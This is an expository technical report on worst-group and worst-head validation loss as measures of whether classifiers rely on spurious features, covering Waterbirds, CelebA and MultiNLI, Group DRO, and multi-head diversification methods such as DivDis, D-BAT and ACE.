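# Worst-Group and Worst-Head Validation Loss as Tests of Whether a Model Has Learned a Minority-Correlated Feature

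## The setting: two features that usually agree

Worst-group validation loss and worst-head validation loss are two scores for finding out which features a classifier has learned from its training data. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, and a feature is a property of the input that it can use to do so. Usually more than one feature would work. When two features indicate the same class on nearly every training example, a model can do very well using only one of them, and its average loss over all examples shows little about which one it uses. Worst-group loss is the loss on the kind of example that the model handles worst, and worst-head loss is a counterpart for models with several outputs.

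Most of the research behind these scores is about spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the right answer that hold in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A model that relies on such a link appears to work well until it is used on data where the link doesn't hold.

### Waterbirds

The standard example is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. The model has to predict the label, which is either waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) or landbird (every other species). The scene is either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water scenes and 95% of the landbirds appear on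 land scenes.

Crossing the two features gives a grid of four groups, where a group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the other feature. These are the training images in each:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 (aligned) | 184 (conflicting) |
| **Waterbird** | 56 (conflicting) | 1,057 (aligned) |

An example is aligned if the bird and background indicate the same label, and conflicting if they indicate different labels. The two aligned groups are the majority groups, and the two conflicting groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, are the minority groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021), a paper on training without group annotations, also uses this naming.

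A model that answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" whenever it is forest gets all 4,555 aligned images right and all 240 conflicting ones wrong. Its accuracy is 95%, even though its answers don't depend on the bird.

The same model would score 50% on the held-out images, because Sagawa and colleagues put half of each type of bird on each background there. They did this because a random split would have left too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on that group. But when they report average test accuracy, they weight the groups by their training proportions, which brings the background-only model back to 95%. An "average accuracy" on Waterbirds can therefore mean either the weighted or the unweighted figure.

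### Loss, and what ordinary training does with it

Accuracy is the share of examples the model gets right. Loss is a finer measure that also accounts for confidence. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ for each example, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9, 0.69 when the model splits its probability evenly between two classes, and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01, so a confident mistake adds much more to the loss than an uncertain guess.

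Ordinary training minimizes the average of this loss over the training examples. The technical name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. As Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, that average is also an average over groups:

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g p_g L_g$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of the data in group $g$ and $L_g$ is the average loss within it. Worst-group loss replaces the weighted sum with the largest $L_g$. In Waterbirds the weights are 0.730 for landbirds on land, 0.220 for waterbirds on water, 0.038 for landbirds on water and 0.012 for waterbirds on land. A model can do very badly on the last group and raise the weighted sum only slightly.

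A model that used only the fact that 77% of the training birds are landbirds would have an average loss of about 0.54. The best model that used only the background would have an average loss of about 0.17, more than two thirds lower.

Training can fail to settle on the bird even though the bird matches the label in every image. Ye and colleagues attribute this to ease of learning. ERM does not account for which feature is spurious, so if the spurious one correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn, the model will rely on it. They connect this with simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit simple patterns, such as a background, before intricate ones, such as the shape of an object. In this report, the easy feature is the one that training tends to pick up first, and the target feature is the one an evaluator wants to check for.

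Once a model has learned to classify by background, most of its remaining loss comes from the 240 conflicting images, and a large network can remove that loss by memorizing them. The ERM models of Sagawa and colleagues seem to have done something like this. Trained until they fitted the data, they reached at least 99.9% accuracy on even their worst training group but still failed on many new images from the worst group at test time. This is why the scores use a validation set, which the model did not train on. Measured by worst-group loss on the training set, those models would have looked nearly perfect.

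### Complete and incomplete correlation

The 240 conflicting images are the only evidence in the training labels that the task is about birds. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces a variant, Waterbirds-CC, that removes them and keeps only the two majority groups in the labelled training data. It also introduces similar variants of two other benchmarks. The correlation, which is incomplete in the original Waterbirds, is then complete in the labelled training data, so a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier both have a loss of zero there.

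Under incomplete correlation, the labels favour the target feature, even if only slightly, and a better training method might detect this. The labels favour neither feature under complete correlation, and Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call the right generalization "fundamentally underspecified". Choosing between the features then requires unlabelled data, a few extra labels, or a preference built into the model.

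The mix rate measures how far a dataset is from complete correlation. For two features $f_1$ and $f_2$ it is the probability that they disagree on an example:

$$r = P\big(f_1(x) \neq f_2(x)\big)$$

Daniels and colleagues define the mix rate for the target data, on which the model will eventually have to work. With more than two features, they count any example on which at least two disagree. The mix rate can also be calculated for other datasets. It is 0.05 for the Waterbirds training set, 0.5 for the Waterbirds validation and test sets, and 0 for the Waterbirds-CC training set. Lee and colleagues use a "mix ratio" with a different scale, on which 1 means that the training data have the same distribution as the target data. If the two features are balanced and independent in the target data, a mix ratio of 1 corresponds to a mix rate of 0.5.

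When two features predict the training labels equally well, one option is to learn both. Lee and colleagues train a network with a shared body and several heads, which are small output classifiers rather than attention heads. Every head learns to predict the same training labels with cross-entropy, while an extra loss term encourages the heads to make different predictions on unlabelled data that include examples where the features conflict. In their example, the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. Ideally, one head learns to classify by animal and the other by background, and a single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to tell which head is which.

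HappyFaces, a dataset from the company Aligned AI, is a clear example of the ambiguity. Each image is a face, smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled part, the word always matches the expression. An unlabelled part contains all four combinations of word and expression, and a validation part contains them in equal numbers. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, and the pair is scored by an early rule related to worst-head loss.

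### CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues also set up two benchmarks from existing data, and much of the later work reports results on all three. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is their recorded gender. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment) or does neither (neutral). Crowdworkers often used a negation when writing a contradiction, so the spurious feature is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing".

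The group sizes below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on a training method for such groups. The training sets contain 4,795 examples for Waterbirds, 162,770 for CelebA and 206,175 for MultiNLI.

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird, land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| | Landbird, water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird, land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
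| | Waterbird, water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Not blond, woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | Not blond, man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | Blond, woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| | Blond, man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 | 22,814 | 34,597 |
| | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 | 4,634 | 6,655 |
| | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 | 26,949 | 40,496 |
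| | Entailment, negation | 1,521 | 613 | 886 |
| | Neutral, no negation | 66,630 | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| | Neutral, negation | 1,992 | 797 | 1,148 |

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a different version of Waterbirds. Its validation set also has 1,199 images but is as skewed as the training set, with groups of 898, 47, 13 and 241. Depending on the version, the validation loss for waterbirds on land is computed from either 133 images or 13.

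The two features agree most of the time only in Waterbirds. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists how likely each label is given the spurious feature, and in CelebA the link is lopsided. In the training set, 98% of men are not blond, but neither are 76% of women. A model that answered "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would be right 55% of the time, while one that never answered "blond" would be right 85% of the time. Women without blond hair are the largest group in the data, even though they go against the stereotype. Blond men are the group to worry about, because they make up less than 1% of the data.

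In MultiNLI the link is even weaker. Pairs with a negation word are contradictions 76% of the time, but only 7% of the training pairs have one, and its absence is almost no help in predicting the label. The best classifier that used negation alone would get about 38% right, compared with 33% for guessing. So a model that uses only the spurious feature is a reasonable simplification of what can go wrong in Waterbirds, but a poor one for the other two datasets. In those two, a bad score on a small group suggests that the model uses the target feature most of the time but that the spurious feature overrides it in some cases.

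### Which feature is the spurious one

Nothing in the Waterbirds images makes the background the wrong feature to use. Someone mapping habitats would want the background and regard the bird as a distraction. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers mostly objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not what a person would use, or did social harm. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is desirable depends on what the developer intends, which seems right for these scores.

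The same test can also be used for either feature. The four cells of the grid stay the same, and the evaluator changes only which answer counts as correct. Daniels and colleagues do this with Waterbirds, scoring models on both the bird and the background. Their ordinary ERM classifier, trained on bird labels, gets 84.7% for the bird and 63.1% for the background. A single two-class output cannot do well on both, because when bird and background conflict, an answer that is right about one is wrong about the other. A Redwood Research post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, starts without treating either feature as spurious. In one example, the researchers train a language model to tell Spanish code from English prose, then test it on Spanish prose and English code to see whether it has learned the language or the presence of code.

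A target feature is minority-correlated when only a small share of the data distinguishes it from the easy feature. The target feature itself need not be rare. Every image in Waterbirds contains a bird whose type matches the label, but the bird and the background indicate different labels in only a small share of the images.

"Learned" is also ambiguous, because a network can encode a feature, meaning that the feature can be read off its internal activations, without using it to produce its output. Researchers test for encoding by training a probe, a small separate classifier, on those activations. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that early work largely assumed that the network uses whatever a probe finds. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that an internal representation can hold information "that downstream computation never accesses". Worst-group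 loss depends only on the model's outputs, so a network can score badly on waterbirds on land even if it encodes the type of bird well. Experiments that retrain only a network's last layer suggest that this is common.

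## Computing worst-group loss, and what the average hides

To compute worst-group loss, an evaluator needs a validation set in which every example has a group label as well as a class label. There are three steps:

1. Run the model on the whole validation set and record the loss on each example.
2. Sort the examples by group and average the losses within each group.
3. Take the largest of those averages.

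If group $g$ has $n_g$ validation examples and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, this is

$$L_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell_i, \qquad L_{\text{worst}} = \max_g L_g$$

A group of 50 examples therefore counts for as much as a group of 950. Worst-group accuracy works in the same way, except that each example contributes 1 if the model's answer $\hat{y}_i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the evaluator takes the smallest group average:

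$$\text{Acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i], \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{worst}} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g$$

*Just Train Twice* uses worst-group error, which is 1 minus worst-group accuracy. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, prints the accuracy formula with an indicator that equals 1 for wrong answers, so code that copies it literally would compute the error rate of the best group.

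The maximum can range only over groups that have examples. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a paper on image classifiers that use shortcuts, therefore takes the minimum over non-empty groups in its definition. The condition matters because the missing group is often the one that would expose the shortcut. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) uses ISIC, a collection of skin images to be classified as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign images (8,349 of 17,881) show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the 2,513 malignant ones do. A model could treat every patch as proof that the lesion is benign and still do well in all three groups that exist. So the researchers created the fourth group by adding patches to malignant images, away from the lesion. Their ordinary ERM classifier scored 86.9% on average and 34.4% on its worst group.

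### Two models with almost the same average

Suppose a validation set has 2,000 examples, half with each label, and 95% of the examples with each label are aligned. Each of the two aligned groups then has 950 examples, and each of the two conflicting groups has 50.

Model S follows the easy feature and always gives probability 0.99 to the label that this feature indicates. Its loss is $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.010$ on an aligned example and $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.61$ on a conflicting one. Model T follows the target feature, though imperfectly. It is right on 94% of the examples in every group and always gives its answer probability 0.94, so its average loss in each group is

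$$0.94 \times (-\ln 0.94) + 0.06 \times (-\ln 0.06) \approx 0.227$$

| | Examples | S: accuracy | S: loss | T: accuracy | T: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each aligned group | 950 | 100% | 0.010 | 94% | 0.227 |
| Each conflicting group | 50 | 0% | 4.61 | 94% | 0.227 |
| Average over all examples | 2,000 | 95% | 0.240 | 94% | 0.227 |
| Worst group | | 0% | 4.61 | 94% | 0.227 |

Anyone choosing by average accuracy would pick S, which gets every conflicting example wrong. T has a slightly lower average loss, but only because S is overconfident. If S assigned its answers probability 0.95, which is how often they are right, its average loss would drop to 0.199, below T's, but its worst-group loss would still be 3.00.

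A stronger correlation also puts S ahead on both averages. When 99% of the examples are aligned, S has an average loss of 0.056 against 0.227 for T, and an average accuracy of 99% against 94%. If a share $r$ of the examples are conflicting, the average loss of S is about $0.010 + 4.595\,r$, while that of T stays at 0.227. S has the lower average loss when $r$ is below about 4.7%, and the higher average accuracy when it is below 6%. The worst-group figures don't depend on $r$, as long as the validation set contains some conflicting examples.

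The average loss still correctly estimates how well a model will do on new data with the same mix of groups, and S is the better model for such data. But if the mix changes to half aligned and half conflicting, the average loss of S rises to 2.31, which can't be predicted from the original average alone.

### Group DRO: training on the worst group

The metric comes from this concern with changing mixes. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), an older idea from statistics and operations research, defines a set of distributions that the model might encounter and trains it to do well on the worst of them. The set is hard to choose because, if it is too broad, training focuses on data that would never occur.

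Group DRO limits the set to different mixtures of known groups. Earlier researchers had applied it to changes in the mix of labels or of data sources. Sagawa and colleagues defined the groups by label and spurious attribute, and applied the method to networks large enough to fit all their training data. If $q_g$ is the share of group $g$ in some future dataset, the worst average loss over all possible mixtures is

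$$\max_q \sum_g q_g L_g = \max_g L_g$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it. So worst-group loss is also the highest average loss the model could have on any mix of the same groups, provided the examples within each group stay similar.

Group DRO trains a network to make this quantity small on the training data. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and repeats the following steps:

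1. Pick a group at random, draw a training example from it and compute the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on that example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so their examples change the network more. The method uses small batches and adds less than 5% to the training time. An earlier version picked the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. They proved that their version converges when the loss is a convex function of the network's parameters. The loss of a deep network isn't convex, so the case for using the method there is experimental. The method needs a group label for every training example, but not for new examples once the model is in use.

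At first it mostly didn't work. These are the worst-group test accuracies, in percent, for ERM and Group DRO under different training settings:

| Setting | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
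| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |
| Best of a wider search | 63.7 | 91.4 | 47.8 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, Group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Networks trained with either Group DRO or standard training had fitted nearly all their training data, so even the largest group loss on that data was close to zero and Group DRO had almost nothing left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly on all three benchmarks, but Group DRO's 17-point gain on Waterbirds is not small.

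The remedy was much stronger regularization, meaning anything that stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. One form is an $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised that multiple from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The other is early stopping, which for these two image datasets meant a single pass through the training data. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but larger $\ell_2$ penalties did not.

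A network that can't fit everything has to get some training examples wrong, and the training objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the ERM network got only 35.7% of its worst training group right, while the Group DRO network got 97.5%. These differences carried over to new images. Regularizing ERM without Group DRO lowered its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3% with the penalty, and to 6.7% with early stopping. The early-stopped network still averaged 93.8%. Those two scores are close to the 0% and 95% of the imaginary model S, so that model is more realistic than it may seem.

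Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size in the training set and $C$ is a constant they tuned. At $C = 2$ this adds about 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the small group has to reach a lower training loss before the method shifts weight to the others. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

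Group DRO lowered average accuracy in the wider search as well, from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA and from 82.8% to 81.4% on MultiNLI. *The Clever Hans Mirage* calls the trade-off between average and worst-group performance "irreconcilable" and asks whether the worst group is a good thing to optimize. The example of S and T would lead one to expect some drop in the average, because the easy feature does help on most of the data. Here the drop was at most 3.5 points, while the worst group gained between 11 and 41 points.

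Group DRO is still a common point of comparison, though it is no longer clearly the best method. *SAGE* (2026) lists it at 89.9% on the worst Waterbirds group, against 92.9% for last-layer retraining, which refits only the network's final layer on group-balanced data. On CelebA the two are about level, at 88.9% and 88.3%. Le and colleagues found a much wider gap on the skin images, with 59.0% for Group DRO and 77.7% for last-layer retraining. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested both methods with very little data and very strong correlations, and found that methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than either. But Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to a model that had already learned the shortcut, whereas researchers normally use it from the start of training.

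### The average on a rebalanced test set

Conflicting images make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set but 50% of its rebalanced test set. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this with an adjusted average, which weights the accuracy in each test group by that group's share $p_g$ of the training set:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{adj}} = \sum_g p_g^{\text{train}}\,\text{Acc}_g^{\text{test}}$$

*Just Train Twice* gives the group accuracies of an ERM classifier, which show how much this matters. The classifier is right on 99.3% of landbirds on land, 96.3% of waterbirds on water, 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. With the training weights, its average is

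$$0.730 \times 99.3 + 0.220 \times 96.3 + 0.038 \times 73.3 + 0.012 \times 72.6 \approx 97.3$$

Without the adjustment, the model gets 85.9% of test images right. This figure estimates accuracy on data where the background gives no clue to the bird, while the adjusted figure estimates accuracy on new data with the same mix of groups as the training set. CelebA and MultiNLI don't need the adjustment, because their test sets have roughly the same proportions as their training sets.

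The adjusted figure has become the convention for Waterbirds, and later papers such as *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) use it, but not all papers do. *DRoP* (2024), a paper on discarding part of the training data, plots both versions. Its weighted average falls rapidly when little training data is left. The paper uses the weighted average for a fair comparison with earlier methods, then switches to the plain share, which it calls more standard.

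The name "adjusted average" is also easy to confuse with "adjusted accuracy", which *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, uses for accuracy on a group-balanced dataset. The two adjustments are almost opposite. For the classifier above, the adjusted accuracy would be 85.4%, while the adjusted average of Sagawa and colleagues is 97.3%.

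### Other scores from the same groups

Researchers also report several other metrics calculated from the group accuracies. These can be nearly the same as worst-group accuracy or very different from it. The figures below, in percent, combine the group accuracies of the ERM classifiers in *Just Train Twice* with the group sizes in *Mind the GAP*. The conflicting groups in CelebA are blond men and non-blond women. In MultiNLI, they are contradiction pairs without a negation word, and entailment and neutral pairs with one.

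| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (adjusted for Waterbirds) | 97.3 | 95.6 | 82.4 |
| Mean over groups | 85.4 | 82.7 | 81.3 |
| All conflicting examples together | 73.1 | 94.2 | 76.8 |
| Mean over conflicting groups | 73.0 | 71.2 | 75.1 |
| Smallest training group | 72.6 | 47.2 | 80.4 |
| Worst group | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 |
| Average minus worst group | 24.7 | 48.4 | 14.5 |

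Le and colleagues define **minority-group accuracy** as accuracy on the group with the fewest training examples. Which group is smallest depends only on the data, but which group is worst also depends on the model. The two are the same in Waterbirds and CelebA. In MultiNLI, the smallest group is entailment pairs with a negation word, on which the classifier scores 80.4%, but its worst group is neutral pairs with a negation word, on which it scores 67.9%.

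The worst group can also change during training. When Sagawa and colleagues set the constant $C$ too high on Waterbirds, the model did better on waterbirds on land but worse on landbirds on land. In such a case, minority-group accuracy rises even if the model is now failing on another group.

The meaning of "minority" also varies. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) first uses it for the smallest groups in each class, but its formal definition covers every group except the largest, which would include the 1,057 waterbirds on water. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) uses it for examples on which the spurious correlation doesn't hold. These meanings conflict in CelebA, where women without blond hair go against the correlation but are the largest group. Le and colleagues list them as a minority with 14% of the data and give blond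 women 44%, but the counts in *Mind the GAP* show the two groups' sizes reversed.

**Accuracy on conflicting examples.** This is the most direct test of whether a model follows the easy feature, and in a symmetrical case like S and T it equals worst-group accuracy for S. It can be badly misleading when one conflicting group is much larger than another. CelebA's test set has 9,767 women who are not blond and only 180 blond men. Accuracy on the two groups pooled is 94.2%, although the classifier gets fewer than half of the blond men right. *The Clever Hans Mirage* defines the score as the mean of the conflicting groups' accuracies, which lowers it to 71.2%, still 24 points above the worst group.

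A model can also score well on conflicting examples for the wrong reason. If it always answered the opposite of what the background indicated, it would get 100% of them right and 0% of the aligned ones. Its worst-group accuracy would then be 0%, because that metric includes the aligned groups. *Inference Dynamics* checks for a milder form of this problem, in which correcting a shortcut spoils answers that were already right, by reporting accuracy on aligned examples alongside worst-group accuracy.

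**Mean over groups.** Giving every group equal weight removes the effect of group size, but high accuracy in some groups can still offset low accuracy in another. A model with 100% accuracy in three groups and 76% in the fourth averages 94%, the same as T. *Deep Attention Reweighting* rejects average group accuracy as misleading because a model can score well on the majority groups by using the spurious feature. That seems too strong, since the mean still easily separates S (50%) from T (94%). The mean is a poor choice mainly when only one group among many has low accuracy.

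The difference also matters for training. Sampling every group equally often minimizes the mean loss over groups, whereas Group DRO minimizes the maximum. When Sagawa and colleagues compared the two, equal sampling reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, somewhat below Group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8%, below even ERM's 66.4%, while Group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling seems to have emphasized the rare groups too much there and hurt accuracy on the others.

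A reported worst-group accuracy can also be an average itself. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) finds the lowest accuracy among four groups for each of several attributes, then averages these minimums across the attributes. If the worst group had 90% accuracy for one attribute and 40% for another, the reported "worst" accuracy would be 65%, which is neither group's accuracy.

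**The gap between average and worst group.** Le and colleagues treat a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as a strong sign that a model relies on a spurious correlation. The gap is useful for detecting this, but it doesn't measure how well the model performs. A model that guesses at random between two labels has a gap of zero. The gap can also shrink because average accuracy has fallen. Group DRO reduced the gap on Waterbirds from 33.3 points to 2.1, and 3.5 points of that reduction came from the lower average.

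Some of the gap may have nothing to do with the spurious feature. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) compares the worst-group loss with the average loss inside a single class, which removes differences between classes. For the CelebA classifier, accuracy is 95.6% overall, 86.3% on blond people and 47.2% on blond men. So about 9 of the 48 points are the gap between the overall average and blond people, and the other 39 are the gap between blond people and blond men. A model trained on balanced data can also serve as a baseline. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) trains two models on chest X-rays, a balanced one with 2,500 images from each of four groups and an unbalanced one with groups of 25, 4,975, 4,975 and 25. If the unbalanced model relies on the shortcut, its worst-group accuracy should be well below that of the balanced model.

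Le and colleagues also measure the gap between accuracy on the official test set and accuracy on a test set in which the attribute and label are uncorrelated. The attribute and label are already uncorrelated in the official Waterbirds test set, so with plain average accuracy the gap would be close to zero for any model, even S.

These scores measure how many members of a group the model gets right. They don't measure precision, the share of the model's "blond" answers that are correct, so they don't show how far to trust a particular answer. Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and the precision of the worst class. Such a trade-off can arise in the CelebA test set, which has 180 blond men and 7,535 men who are not blond. The ERM classifier correctly calls about 85 of the men blond and wrongly calls about 53 blond, so about 62% of its "blond" answers for men are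 right. A model with 88.9% accuracy in every group would find about 160 of the blond men, but it would also call about 836 other men blond, so only 16% of its "blond" answers for men would be right.

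## Scoring several heads by the worst one

A network with several heads can learn two features that fit the training labels equally well, because a disagreement term on unlabelled data pushes the heads towards different answers. The developer can decide later which feature the task needs. An evaluator can check that every feature has its own head by looking at the head that has learned its feature least well.

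Different random starting points don't usually produce this variety. Lee and colleagues trained two separate networks, without a disagreement term, on Waterbirds-CC, the version of Waterbirds with no conflicting images in the labelled data. Worst-group accuracy was 34.8% when they ensembled the two networks and 36.0% when they used a few extra labels to pick the better one. Two heads trained with a disagreement term reached 82.4%.

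### Three disagreement terms

**DivDis**, the method of Lee and colleagues, makes the heads' answers statistically independent on the unlabelled data. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of unlabelled examples on which the first head answers $a$ and the second answers $b$, and let $p_1(a)$ and $p_2(b)$ be the shares for each head alone. The extra loss is the mutual information between the two heads:

$$L_{\text{MI}} = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p_1(a)\,p_2(b)}$$

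The mutual information between two heads' answers is zero when knowing one answer doesn't help predict the other. Lee and colleagues preferred independence to disagreement because a classifier and its opposite disagree on every example while relying on the same feature. An optional second term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix. Without it, a head could become independent of the other by giving every unlabelled image the same answer.

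**D-BAT** (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) penalizes agreement on each unlabelled example separately. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, define the penalty on an example as

$$A = -\ln\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

where $p_1(0)$ is now the probability that the first model gives to class 0 on that example. The sum in brackets is the chance that the two answers would differ if each model drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. D-BAT uses separate networks, each of which counts as a head for scoring. It trains the first in the ordinary way, then trains the second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first. The researchers found that training both at once was unstable.

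**ACE** (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), the method of Daniels and colleagues, asks for disagreement on only some of the examples. The developer sets a lower bound on the mix rate of the unlabelled data. With two heads, there are two patterns of disagreement: the first head answers 0 and the second 1, or the reverse. For each batch of unlabelled examples, ACE does the following:

1. For each example and each pattern, multiply the heads' probabilities to get the chance that the heads show that pattern.
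2. For each pattern, select the $k$ examples with the highest chance.
3. Treat the pattern as the correct pair of answers for those examples, and train both heads towards it with cross-entropy.

With a batch of 64 and a lower bound of 0.5 split evenly between the patterns, $k$ is 16. The rest of the batch adds nothing to the term. The heads therefore become more confident where they already disagree most, and nothing trains them to disagree on the other images. The bound rises from zero during training. "ACE 0.1" and "ACE 0.5" are versions with final bounds of 0.1 and 0.5.

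HappyFaces illustrates how the terms differ. Its images show smiling or unsmiling faces with the caption "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across them. Suppose the first head follows the caption, the face and caption conflict in half of the unlabelled images, and every head assigns probability 0.99 to its answer. The table shows each term for three possible second heads. The DivDis column uses only the heads' answers, and the ACE column assumes a bound of 0.5.

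| What the second head follows | Fits the training labels? | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The caption | Yes | 0.69 | 3.92 | 9.23 |
| The expression | Yes | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 |
| The opposite of the caption | No | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

DivDis favours the expression, as intended. D-BAT favours the opposite of the caption, which conflicts with the training labels, so the result depends on how much weight the developer gives the disagreement term. ACE scores the expression and the opposite of the caption equally, and the training labels then rule out the opposite of the caption.

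If every unlabelled image were conflicting, the expression would always be the opposite of the caption. D-BAT's term for the expression would fall to 0.02, but the mutual information would rise to 0.69, the same as for a second copy of the caption head. Pagliardini and colleagues use such a case to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity. Their objection and Lee and colleagues' argument about exact opposites are both correct, but for different unlabelled data.

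Daniels and colleagues proved which mix rates suit each method, in the sense that the pair of true features gets the lowest possible disagreement loss. For D-BAT the mix rate has to be exactly 1. For DivDis it has to be the rate at which the features are independent. If $a$ and $b$ are the shares of class 1 for the two features, that rate is

$$r^* = a(1-b) + (1-a)b$$

which is 0.5 whenever either feature is evenly split. ACE needs only that each pattern of disagreement is at least as common as its lower bound. This property is necessary but doesn't guarantee success, since ordinary training with no disagreement term has it too.

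Experiments on six datasets with complete correlation mostly followed the theory. DivDis got its best results at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. ACE 0.5 beat the other methods at 0.5 and above but did poorly below its bound, where ACE 0.1 did better. D-BAT's median result was low at every mix rate, which Daniels and colleagues attribute to datasets where neither feature is much simpler than the other. On those datasets, the first network may learn a mixture of the two features, so the second has no clean feature left to learn.

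### Defining worst-head loss

"Worst-head loss" is not a standard term, unlike "worst-group accuracy". The definition here combines two published practices. Daniels and colleagues match each head to a feature before scoring it, and Aligned AI, the company behind HappyFaces, requires both classifiers in a pair to pass the same threshold.

The evaluator needs a validation set with a correct answer for every feature, such as both the expression and the caption. Let $L(h_i, f_j)$ be the average loss of head $i$ on that set when feature $j$ supplies the correct answers. The calculation has four steps:

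1. Compute the loss of every head against every feature.
2. List the possible matchings, each of which gives every head a different feature.
3. For each matching, find the largest loss of any head on its own feature.
4. Keep the matching for which this largest loss is smallest.

If $\pi(i)$ is the feature that a matching gives to head $i$, then

$$L_{\text{worst-head}} = \min_{\pi}\,\max_i\, L\big(h_i, f_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

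For accuracy, the evaluator instead finds the lowest accuracy under each matching and keeps the matching where this minimum is highest. Two heads have 2 possible matchings, three have 6 and five have 120. When there are more heads than features, each feature gets a different head and the evaluator ignores the unmatched heads.

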